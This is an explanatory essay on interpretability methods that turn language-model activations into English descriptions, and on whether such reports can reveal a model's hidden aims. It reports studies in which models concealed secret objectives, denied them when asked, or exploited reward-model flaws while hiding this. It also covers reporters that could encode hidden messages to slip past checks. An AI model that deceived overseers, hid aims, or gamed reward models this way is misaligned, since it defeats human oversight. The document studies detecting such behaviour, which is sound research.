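# Asking a language model to explain its own internal concepts

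## What does it mean for a model to explain its own concepts?

A large language model continues text by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Even the people who trained the model can't read these lists directly, so interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent. In one newer method, called self-explanation, researchers feed some of these numbers to a language model, often a copy of the one under study, and get back a description in ordinary English. Developers hope to use these descriptions to learn what a model is aiming at, including aims that never show up in its replies.

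The *target model* is the model whose internals someone wants to understand. The *explainer* is the model that writes the description. They are usually different models, though the word "self" makes this easy to forget, and sometimes they are the same one.

### Activations and features

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, with "A rhyming couplet: He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

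A model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or special characters. The line break is also a token, and here it is the last one in the prompt. The model produces its output one token at a time, so it has not yet written any of the second line when it processes the line break.

For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers that passes through a stack of *layers*. Inside each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes the information at each position. The layer then adds its result to the list rather than overwriting it. *CircuitSteer* (2026) writes this update as $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$, where $h_\ell$ is the list entering layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is everything the layer computes. The running total is called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and writes to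 it, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes it as a shared communication channel.

An *activation* is the state of that list at one layer and one position. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) examines a small open model in which each activation consists of 3,584 numbers. For the couplet, the interesting activation is the one at the line break, after the model has processed "grab it" and before it writes the first word of its reply.

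A single number in the list rarely means much on its own. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, which is called superposition, so one neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for *features*. A feature is a direction $v$ in the space of possible activations that they take to stand for one concept, and the inner product $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how strongly an activation $h$ expresses it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a direction that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", which "city names" would describe well. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) points to a large body of evidence that models store features as directions, but Lindsey and colleagues admit that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

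### Reading an activation, and changing it

A researcher can use a *probe* to test whether the activation at the line break already carries the coming rhyme. The researcher picks the property in advance and trains a simple classifier to detect it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, collected completions of 1,200 couplets from open models and trained linear probes on 1,000 of them to predict the rhyme word, which came on average eight tokens later. In the largest model of each of the three families (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), the probe did clearly better at the line break than at the first token of the new line. This fits much better with the models gathering information about the rhyme at the line break than with that information simply building up as the line goes on.

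A *sparse autoencoder* needs no property picked in advance. It is a small network that re-expresses an activation as a much longer list $z$, nearly all zeros, and then rebuilds the activation from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training pushes the network to use few entries at once. Each entry of $z$ has its own direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and these directions are the candidate features. The set that Li and colleagues used for the model Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features per layer, 32 times the length of the activation.

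The features have no names at first, so a person, or more often another language model, reads passages where a feature is strongly active and writes a short *dictionary label*. In the automated version that Li and colleagues describe, a second model uses each candidate label alone to predict where the feature should be active, and the method keeps the label whose predictions correlate best with the feature's actual activity. A dictionary label is therefore already an explanation in words, but an outside observer has inferred it from examples of text.

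Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features across all layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. At a line break in a poem, they found active features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written either word. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, their tool may have missed the planned words, or the model may not have planned.

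Finding a feature does not show that the model uses it, so researchers test this by changing the model's activations. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, $h' = h + \lambda v$, and the model continues from the result. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025), a plain-language account of the same work, adds that injecting "green" produced a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Over a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

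*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the line break of one couplet with the activation from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching at layer 33 switched the rhyme in 63% of completions, though the uncertainty is wide (48% to 78%) because they used only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same operation did almost nothing at any layer. A probe could detect the rhyme at the line break in those models as well, but the rhyme they produced still depended on the last word of the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026) found a similar pattern using steering. Among the models it tested, the effect at the line break was pronounced only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

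An activation can hold information that the model does not use from that location, even if an explainer reports that information in fluent English.

### Which model is doing the explaining?

Researchers use "self-explanation" for at least three procedures. They differ in which model writes the explanation and what information that model has.

The most familiar way is to ask the target model about itself in conversation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, got 95, and then asked how it had arrived there. The model described the school method, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. But they had found that one pathway inside the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another looked up the last digit in what amounts to a memorised table, and the model then combined the two. They think the model learned to explain sums by imitating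 explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process that nobody wrote down. Its explanation therefore need not match its calculation. Asking about the couplet has a further problem. If someone asks afterwards whether "rabbit" was the plan all along, the finished poem is already in the conversation, and a model could answer yes from that alone.

A researcher can avoid this by supplying an activation instead of the text. The researcher runs the couplet through the target model and saves the activation at the line break. Then the researcher starts a fresh run of the same model, prompts it for the meaning of a placeholder word, and replaces the placeholder's own numbers with the saved activation. Patchscopes and SelfIE both work this way. The explanation now comes from an *unchanged copy*, which has the target model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) but was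 not given the carrot or the request for a poem. It has only one list of numbers from the original run, in a position where it normally receives a word. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that an untrained copy in their set-up produced nonsense, since it had never received a mid-layer activation in that position. Li and colleagues note that SelfIE is sensitive to the scale of the inserted numbers, and they tried five scales for each feature and kept the best result.

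The obvious remedy is to train the copy for the task, which makes it a *decoder*. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies on about a million examples to answer free questions about activations. Their prompt contains question marks as placeholders, and at each one they add a saved activation, rescaled to match the size of the numbers already there:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

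Here $h_i$ is what the decoder had computed at the placeholder and $v_i$ is the activation from the target model. In a natural language autoencoder, the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one fine-tuned copy describes the activation without being given a question, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

In both methods, a fine-tuned copy of the target model writes the explanation, so the explainer's weights differ from the target's. Li and colleagues concede in a footnote that this is not self-explanation "in the strictest sense", because training changes the explainer while the target stays fixed. They still use the term, as does *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) for decoders that explain only their own model's activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects to reading anything psychological into it. On this view, a copy would read the target's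 activations more easily than an unrelated model would because it shares the target's internal format, whether or not anything like introspection is happening. That seems right about the term, but it leaves open how accurate the explanations are.

Some work falls between these cases. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) fine-tunes a model to state the activation of a named neuron at a named word. The model isn't given any activation values, so it has to answer from its own processing of the text, as it would in conversation, but it has been retrained for the task.

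The distinction matters most when the target model might be dishonest. A dishonest model can lie in conversation, so using its testimony as evidence of its honesty is circular. An unchanged copy has the same dispositions as the target model, although the unusual prompt may not trigger them. A fine-tuned copy starts from the same weights, but experiments are needed to find out how its training affects a disposition to conceal.

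### What kind of claim is it?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their method on the carrot couplet with a larger Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the activation at the line break is several paragraphs long. It mentions playful children's verse and a character who takes a carrot, and it repeatedly refers to a line that ends in "rabbit". It also quotes a header, "Foolish poetry!", and the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", neither of which appears in the prompt.

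Denamganaï distinguishes three kinds of truth that a description like this can aim at: truths about the input, truths that the activation itself determines, and truths about the model's whole process, such as what it plans. Comparing one sentence of each kind about the same line break shows how they differ.

The statement "The text contains the phrase 'Wearing my white jacket'" is about the input text. Anyone who reads the prompt can see that it is false, without access to the model.

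The claim "this activation represents the word 'rabbit'" is about what the activation encodes, and we can't check it against the prompt because the prompt doesn't contain the word. Under Denamganaï's strict test, an activation establishes a claim if the claim holds for every run of a model that could have produced that activation. In practice, researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders instead. Conversely, if a poem mentions a carrot, the claim "this activation represents a carrot" could still be false, because an activation need not preserve every detail of its input.

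"The model is composing the second line so that it can end on 'rabbit'" is a claim about what the model is doing. The line's ending on "rabbit" doesn't confirm the claim, because a model that improvised until the last moment and then picked a rhyme could have written the same line. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation, but their interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku confirmed a plan. That result does not necessarily apply to other models. Going by Ma and Rui, it would be true to say that the line break encodes the rhyme in Qwen3-32B, but probably false to say that the model works from a plan stored there. For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to be about a mouse, turned the edit into a steering direction, and got the new rhyme roughly half the time.

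A statement about goals, such as "the model is trying to please whoever grades it", is of this last kind, and it is usually harder to test than a rhyme. Much of the direct evidence on how often descriptions are wrong concerns claims about the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their analysis of false claims covers only that kind. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), accepts that the same tendency to invent could extend to claims about the model's reasoning. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, is more cautious. If a description mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe, the post calls it "implausible" but does not call it false, because nobody can rule out that dogs had some part in the underlying computation.

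## Why can the model's own word not settle what it wants?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model is trying to please whoever grades it. The model's replies may not settle the matter, because a model that simply tries to be helpful would write much the same things. So the developer has an explainer put the model's activations into English, and the explainer reports no such aim. Whether the developer should feel reassured depends on this argument:

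1. The developer asks for a translation because they do not know the target model's goals.
2. They can rely on the translation only if the explainer is honest and is able to put the relevant information into words.
3. The explainer is the target model or a copy of it, so its honesty is part of what they do not know.
4. So before they can rely on the translation, they need some other way to answer the question they hoped it would answer.

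The report could still be true, since a model with no hidden aim would also report having none. But the developer can't tell that model from one that has an aim and hides it.

### What a denial is worth

Bayes' rule puts a number on the problem. If $r$ is the report "I have no hidden aim", then

$$\frac{P(\text{aim}\mid r)}{P(\text{no aim}\mid r)} = \frac{P(r\mid \text{aim})}{P(r\mid \text{no aim})}\times\frac{P(\text{aim})}{P(\text{no aim})}.$$

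The fraction on the far right is the odds of a hidden aim before the developer asks, and the one next to it is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much the report should change those odds. If a deceptive model and an aligned model would both deny a hidden aim 95% of the time, the ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1. A developer who put the chance of a hidden aim at 10% should still put it at 10% after a denial. Asking a hundred times doesn't help if every answer has a ratio of 1. If 99 models in 100 are aligned and all 100 deny having a hidden aim, 99% of the denials are true, but they don't help the developer identify the deceptive model.

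Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, estimated both terms of the ratio for one kind of hidden objective. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 long tasks, such as tutoring a user. In some runs they added a secret objective, such as getting the user's email address, and told the model to keep it confidential. When they asked afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, it never admitted to one. A model without a secret objective would have given the same answer, so the denial couldn't show whether the model had one.

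They then fine-tuned the model on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In each exchange, the model gives a right or wrong answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the model replies honestly. None of the exchanges mention hidden objectives. Even so, the fine-tuned model admitted to its secret objectives with an F1 score of 0.98 (a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect), and it falsely confessed at most 1% of the time. These figures imply that it confessed in about 96% of the runs with a secret. If someone initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model had a secret objective, a denial would lower that to below 0.5%, and a confession would raise it to about 90% or more.

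This result challenges premise 1. The researchers could estimate the ratio because they had written the secret objectives and knew which runs had them. A developer with an ordinary model lacks that knowledge, and the ratio may not carry over. The model could also read the secret objectives in its instructions. A fine-tuned copy that saw only GPT-4.1's finished runs detected the objectives almost as well. Li, Phuong and Tan warn that a model could acquire an aim in training without being able to state it. They also found that fine-tuning made the model less likely to follow its developer's instructions when these conflicted with the user's (compliance fell from 72% to 61%). The model may therefore have made some of its confessions because it had become less likely to obey the order to keep quiet, though they doubt that this is the main cause.

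### Saying what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why training an explainer on questions with known answers, and rewarding it for getting them right, might not solve this problem.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some predicted videos look good only because the actions tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake. To predict the video correctly, the AI has to represent the tampering in some form. The paper therefore proposes adding a *reporter*, which reads the AI's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter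 is trained only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

Training could produce either of two very different reporters. A *direct translator* finds what the AI represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. People know the truth on the training questions, so both reporters give the same answers and score the same. Their answers differ only where people would be wrong, and nobody can write reliable training answers for those cases. If the people who write the training answers occasionally make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistakes.

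Christiano and colleagues considered several repairs and looked for a counterexample to each. One was to have a person secretly tamper with the vault and write the correct answers, so that a reporter simulating an ordinary onlooker would fail. But training could then produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough onlooker who checks for every trick a person might think of. It would still miss tricks that rely on physics people don't understand. Another repair was to penalise complicated reporters, since a translator doesn't need to contain a model of a person. But if the AI's picture of the world is large and foreign enough, translating it could be more complicated than simulating a person. They left some ideas open, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

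The human simulator can give misleading answers without any secret plan, because its training never distinguished the truth from what people believe. In a short dialogue in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a person asks such a model whether it is now completely honest, and it says yes because that is what the person is most likely to believe.

The diamond is also an easy case. Christiano and colleagues chose questions about the physical world and set aside what the AI is "trying" to do and whether it is lying. In simple cases people can check where a diamond is, but even then it is hard to find a model whose aims anyone knows for certain. An explainer trained on questions about the text its target is reading could learn to answer with what a sensible reader of that text would expect the target to be thinking. It would score well but describe a deceptive model as a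 normal one.

### Lying, confabulating and lacking the words

A false "no hidden aim" can have at least three causes, and they leave different traces.

A lying explainer has the information but reports something else because of the consequences of telling the truth. Its errors should be most common where those consequences are bad, and they should change when its instructions or incentives change. It should be accurate about harmless things. GPT-4.1's denials fit this description, since they largely disappeared after some practice at admitting mistakes about school facts.

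Confabulation doesn't require a motive, so it should occur with trivial subjects too, and the invented details should be plausible and vary from one attempt to the next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this in descriptions of activations from a text about Korean history. Claims about the text's theme were more often true than claims about particular names or quotations, and true claims were more likely to recur in descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

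In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) got inaccurate self-reports from a model in a setting where lying would be pointless. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to choose products for 100 fictitious characters. One character, for example, might choose washing machines according to fixed weights on noise, price and three other attributes. The training showed the model which choices were right but never the weights. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to state the weights and compared its answer with the weights its choices implied. Partway through training, the implied weights matched the intended ones well (a correlation of 0.82), but the stated weights barely matched the implied ones (0.25). After more training on choices alone, the two correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

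The remaining possibility is that the information affects the model's behaviour but the explainer can't put it into words. The report should then omit the information or be vague about it, however honest the explainer is, while a probe or an intervention still finds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a planted behaviour set off by a particular trigger. A model may be unable to say what the trigger is even when other tools can detect it. They call this concern speculative and say it has not hindered their own audits. Christiano and colleagues worried about a related case, in which the AI thinks in concepts that have no simple human counterpart.

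These causes can also occur together. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that their model reported badly at first because it stored the preferences in layers too late for its existing mechanisms for making statements to use. They tested this on a 40-layer Qwen model that could not report its preferences accurately after normal training. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, which forced the model to store the preferences early, its reports became much more accurate. If they are right, the early Qwen3-32B had information it could act on but not report, and it gave invented numbers instead. Honesty training would not have helped, because the model was not withholding information it could have reported.

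### Does a decoder's training make it honest?

The main reply to the circle attacks premise 3. A decoder's training rewards something different from the target's. In a natural language autoencoder, the copy that writes descriptions, called the verbalizer, earns a higher reward when its description $z$ lets the other copy, the reconstructor, make a guess $R(z)$ closer to the original activation $h$:

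$$\text{reward} = -\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2.$$

Leaving something out of the description should make the reconstruction worse, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that verbalizers "may report honestly even if the target model would have been dishonest". The reward also involves no human judgement, so it does not directly favour descriptions that people would believe.

But a description can earn the reward without being true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description can still be wrong about what the activation does. They conclude that the method brings back the problem it was supposed to solve.

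Experiments give this some support. Denamganaï took descriptions from one released autoencoder and had another model change a single claim in each, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original description gave a better reconstruction than its altered versions 60.2% of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. On average, a false claim added 0.06 degrees to a reconstruction error of about 22 degrees. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that as few as about 2% of the specific claims in a verbalizer's descriptions mattered to the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to help much in judging individual claims.

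These experiments didn't test claims about goals. If such claims behave like the claims about text, replacing "wants to mislead the grader" with "wants to help the grader" would barely change the verbalizer's reward. Its claims about goals would then depend a lot on how it starts out.

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model or a close relative, and then it learns from descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show Opus a passage and ask what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of the passage. Opus doesn't see the activation, so its answer is an informed guess. That makes the early verbalizer uncomfortably similar to a human simulator, with Opus in place of the human. Later training may not undo a bad start. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a verbalizer that began with entirely implausible descriptions. It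 reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. Less drastic changes to Opus's guesses had less effect.

The Alignment Research Center had already considered rewarding a reporter for helping a second model guess an AI's activations. The Center received 197 proposals for getting an AI to report what it knows, and this idea belonged to one of the main families described in its *ELK prize results*. An obvious problem is that the reporter could hide a code in its phrasing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. The Center also describes a harder case, in which the reporter puts the code into the content of claims that nobody can check. For example, the reporter could include or omit "the camera was tampered with"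 to convey something else. Paraphrasing would not catch this, because a paraphrase keeps the false claim.

A decoder that starts as a copy of its target could inherit the target's dishonesty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually start their decoders for Anthropic's largest models from versions early in the target's training, which may predate an aim the target develops later. They also have one encouraging result from a harder case, in which the autoencoder started as a copy of a model that was already dishonest. For an earlier study, a team that included several of the same researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. The model had learned about the flaws from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. The autoencoder's descriptions nonetheless mentioned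 reward-model flaws and sometimes named the study.

At least one trained habit of concealment did not carry over to the verbalizer. But the target had learned to keep its secret from users, and describing activations is a different task. A model that understood what the descriptions were for might be harder to catch. The verbalizer, a copy of the target, had also absorbed the fictitious study into its own weights, so it is hard to say how much of each description came from the activation. I still read the result as real evidence against the simple form of premise 3. Whether a decoder is honest is still an open question, but it is separate from whether the target is honest. Using an unrelated model as the decoder would remove more of the shared dispositions, but Li and colleagues found that explanations tend to get worse as the explainer and target become less alike.

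### Getting by without the explainer's honesty

Other replies dispute premise 2 by looking for a reason to rely on a report without trusting its author. Atkinson and colleagues call a self-report *faithful* if it is accurate and *grounded* if the process it describes caused it. A model that denies hidden aims out of habit may be accurate, but it would deny them even if it had them, so its denial has a likelihood ratio of 1.

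To test whether a model's reports were grounded in the preferences that drove its choices, researchers estimated how much each part of a small trained add-on contributed when the model made a choice and when it reported its preferences. Across 32 matched pairs of models, the two patterns of contribution overlapped more in accurate reporters (average similarity 0.34) than in inaccurate ones (0.08). The researchers could therefore tell the two groups apart without reading the reports. This method might not detect a model that was lying, because a model may have to consult its real preferences to misstate them. None of the models in the experiment had a reason to lie.

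Dingeto changes the target model instead. He trains simple classifiers alongside it so that chosen content stays easy for a probe to read, then uses an independent probe to check the verbalizer's claims. The probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. But the developer has to choose the content in advance, which is difficult if nobody has thought of the aim.

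A developer can also treat a description as a lead. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a cause and found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. They didn't need to trust the verbalizer, because they could read the training examples.

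That works when a description mentions something suspicious. If it doesn't, the developer again has to ask how often a model with a hidden aim would produce a description that reveals nothing. In the Haiku experiment, the answer depended on the layer. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the general idea of reward-model flaws. Descriptions from one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned some of the model's particular habits, but never the idea that connected them.

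## Can a model describe its activations without training?

Researchers had to train the decoders described so far. Earlier methods used an unchanged copy of the model and relied on what a chat model can already do, such as defining a word or summarising a message.

### Putting an activation in place of a word

Suppose a researcher wants to know what a model has made of the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" at some point in its processing. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set out a general procedure:

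1. Run the target model on the name and save the activation $h_i^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$ of the last token, "Wales".
2. If the explainer is a different model, convert the activation to its format with a function $f$. For an unchanged copy, $f$ does nothing.
3. Start a fresh run on a new prompt with a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X", and pause at layer $\ell^*$.
4. Replace the placeholder's activation, $\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$, and let the model continue until it has written an answer.

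The experiment on the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" used Vicuna 13B, a small open model, and a prompt that listed three other names with descriptions before the placeholder. Given the activation at "Wales" from either of the first two layers, the model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom". From layer 4 it described a title held by queens, and from layer 6 it described Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles. The activation apparently represents only Wales at first, then comes to represent the full name over the next few layers.

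The layer-6 description also gave the years of Diana's birth and death, which the activation may not contain. Once the explainer has identified the person the activation represents, its remaining layers can supply the dates, which it learned in training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the later computation can decode the information from the activation.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed much the same method at about the same time. They also proposed a way to tell what the explainer read from what it merely went on to say. If a description runs "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation might contain all of that or only the mountain. For each token $t_i$ in the description, they compare its probability with and without the activation $h$ in place, given the prompt $I$ and the tokens already written:

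$$\text{relevancy}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}).$$

If "tourist" is about as likely to follow "Mount Everest is a popular" with or without the activation, the word scores near zero and probably didn't come from the activation.

Both teams compared their method with probes. Chen and colleagues took activations from passages about text-based games and had LLaMA-2-70B-Chat choose between two possible states of an object. The model chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, about as often as a probe trained on 100 examples. Guessing would be right about half the time. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested 12 kinds of fact on GPT-J, a small model. Their untrained method did significantly better than probes on six and significantly worse on one. For identifying a company's chief executive, it scored 47.8% and the probe scored 5.0%.

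That second comparison favors the untrained method. Half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a probe. An answer also counted as correct if it appeared within 20 tokens for any insertion layer, and a researcher who doesn't already know the answer can't choose the layer that way.

A familiar association can also outweigh the information in the activation. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the activation at "broccoli" from a sentence about purple broccoli, inserted it into a new prompt and asked whether the colour of x was green or purple. The model answered green. The activation made "purple" more likely than the plain word "broccoli" did, but "green" remained more likely. Across four small models, faithfulness was 18.84% lower on average for objects the model strongly associated with one colour. It improved by up to 33% when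 the researchers subtracted some of the model's default preference from its answer. A model that strongly associates assistants with helpfulness might make the same mistake about an activation that represents some other aim, though Gong and colleagues did not test this.

### How strong, and at which layer?

Unlike an activation saved from a run, a feature has a direction but no length, so a researcher who wants a description of a feature has to choose a length for the vector.

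In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2B, a small Google model, for the meaning of the word "X". At layer 2, they replaced X's activation with a sparse autoencoder feature multiplied by a number, and they found that the choice of number greatly affected the answers. The model gave contradictory descriptions when the number was too small and generic ones, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words", when it was too large.

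They looked for a way to pick the number without knowing the right answer. Their score for each strength was

$$\alpha\cdot\text{similarity} - (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{entropy},$$

where similarity measures how much of the feature is still present in the activation at the end of the prompt, and entropy measures how unsure the model is about the first token of its answer. Of the three best-scoring descriptions for each feature, about 54% agreed with the existing dictionary label, compared with 51% when they used all 32 strengths.

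The model was sometimes right when its explanation disagreed with the dictionary label, which GPT-3.5, a fairly weak model, had written from only a few examples. Kharlapenko and colleagues checked 100 disagreements by hand. On a lenient standard, only the self-explanation was right in 33 cases and only the dictionary label in 9. On a strict standard, the counts were 20 and 21. Much of the difference between the two standards comes from features like one that responds to the word "compile", where the self-explanation gives the meaning of the word but not the word itself. The method does worse on features that have no meaning to define. For a feature that responds to words starting with "Char", one description was "a give or gift", presumably because of "charity".

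The layer also matters, and the best one depends on the question. Chen and colleagues got better answers about objects in the games from later layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that their method did worse than probes mostly in later layers, and they suggest that activations there have shifted towards predicting the next token. Inserting an activation at a late layer causes a different problem, because the explainer's early layers have already processed the placeholder as a literal "x", which can also affect the answer.

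### Planting a thought and asking about it

In most of these experiments, nobody has an independent record of what the activation contains. Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by choosing the content in advance and asking the target model itself about it. This method is called *concept injection*.

To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for the same prompt with other words:

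$$v_c = a_c - \bar a.$$

Lindsey then steered the model with this vector at a chosen strength $\alpha$. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before the question and continued throughout the reply. To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed a thought, name the right concept and remain coherent. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the word, since otherwise it could notice that it kept talking about bread and infer that this was the injected thought.

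Of the nine released Claude models that Lindsey tested, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting, an injection strength of 2 at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The released models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

At low injection strengths, the model usually reported nothing unusual. Sometimes it denied an injection but still showed signs of one, as when it reported no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the concept dominated its response. After an injection of "dust", for example, the model claimed to see a speck of dust. When the injection was in later layers, the model sometimes reported the thought only after it had begun to talk about it.

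The same value of $\alpha$ can also have very different effects at different layers. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found that concept vectors in Gemma-3-27B are about twenty times as long at layer 41 as at layer 21. Some later experiments therefore scale the injection relative to the size of the activation it is added to.

Concept injection provides the ground truth that ordinary self-report lacks, because researchers know which concept they injected. They can also run the same text without the injection, so the model can't infer the answer from the prompt. If the report changes with the injection, it depends on the model's internal state, which is close to what Atkinson and colleagues meant by a grounded report.

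The researcher can also measure both terms of the likelihood ratio. A correct detection is strong evidence of an injection, since it happened in about 20% of trials with an injection and in none of the 100 trials without one. A denial is much weaker evidence against an injection. If nearly all the failures were denials, the likelihood ratio for a denial is about 0.8/1, so someone who initially put the probability of an injection at 50% should lower it only to 44%.

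Even when a model's report is successful, the experiment confirms only that the model detected the injected thought and named the concept correctly. Lindsey warns that other details may be invented, such as Opus 4.1's description of one injected thought as standing out unnaturally.

### Does the model know what it noticed?

Open models show a similar effect, but they are much better at noticing an injection than at naming it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen noticed injections most often when they were made at layer 30, in 53.9% of coherent replies. It named the concept correctly most often with injections at layer 70, but only 13.9% of the time. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time.

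If the model had a vague sense of the concept, its wrong guesses should resemble the right answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual without detecting what it is. On their account, it names the right concept only because steering towards "bread", for example, makes any model more likely to say "bread". Consistent with this, naming got much worse when they stopped the injection before the reply. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also found that detection and naming rely on largely different mechanisms in Gemma3-27B, and that naming happens in later layers.

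Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, have evidence that a model can identify some injected concepts. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first turn of a conversation, and removed it before asking anything. They then gave the model a list of nine concepts and read its choice from a late layer. With one version of the prompt, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that an earlier injection could make a concept's name more likely without the model recognising anything.

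The wording of the prompt had a large effect. With a bare question, the probability that Qwen would report an injection was 0.3% when there was one and 0.2% when there wasn't. Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states raised these to 39.9% and 0.8%. The same document cut Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A model's failure on a single prompt is therefore weak evidence about what it could report.

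### Is it introspection or a bias towards "yes"?

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions whose answer is no and found no increase in yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald tried questions closer to the original question. At one setting, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, but at many other layers it was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

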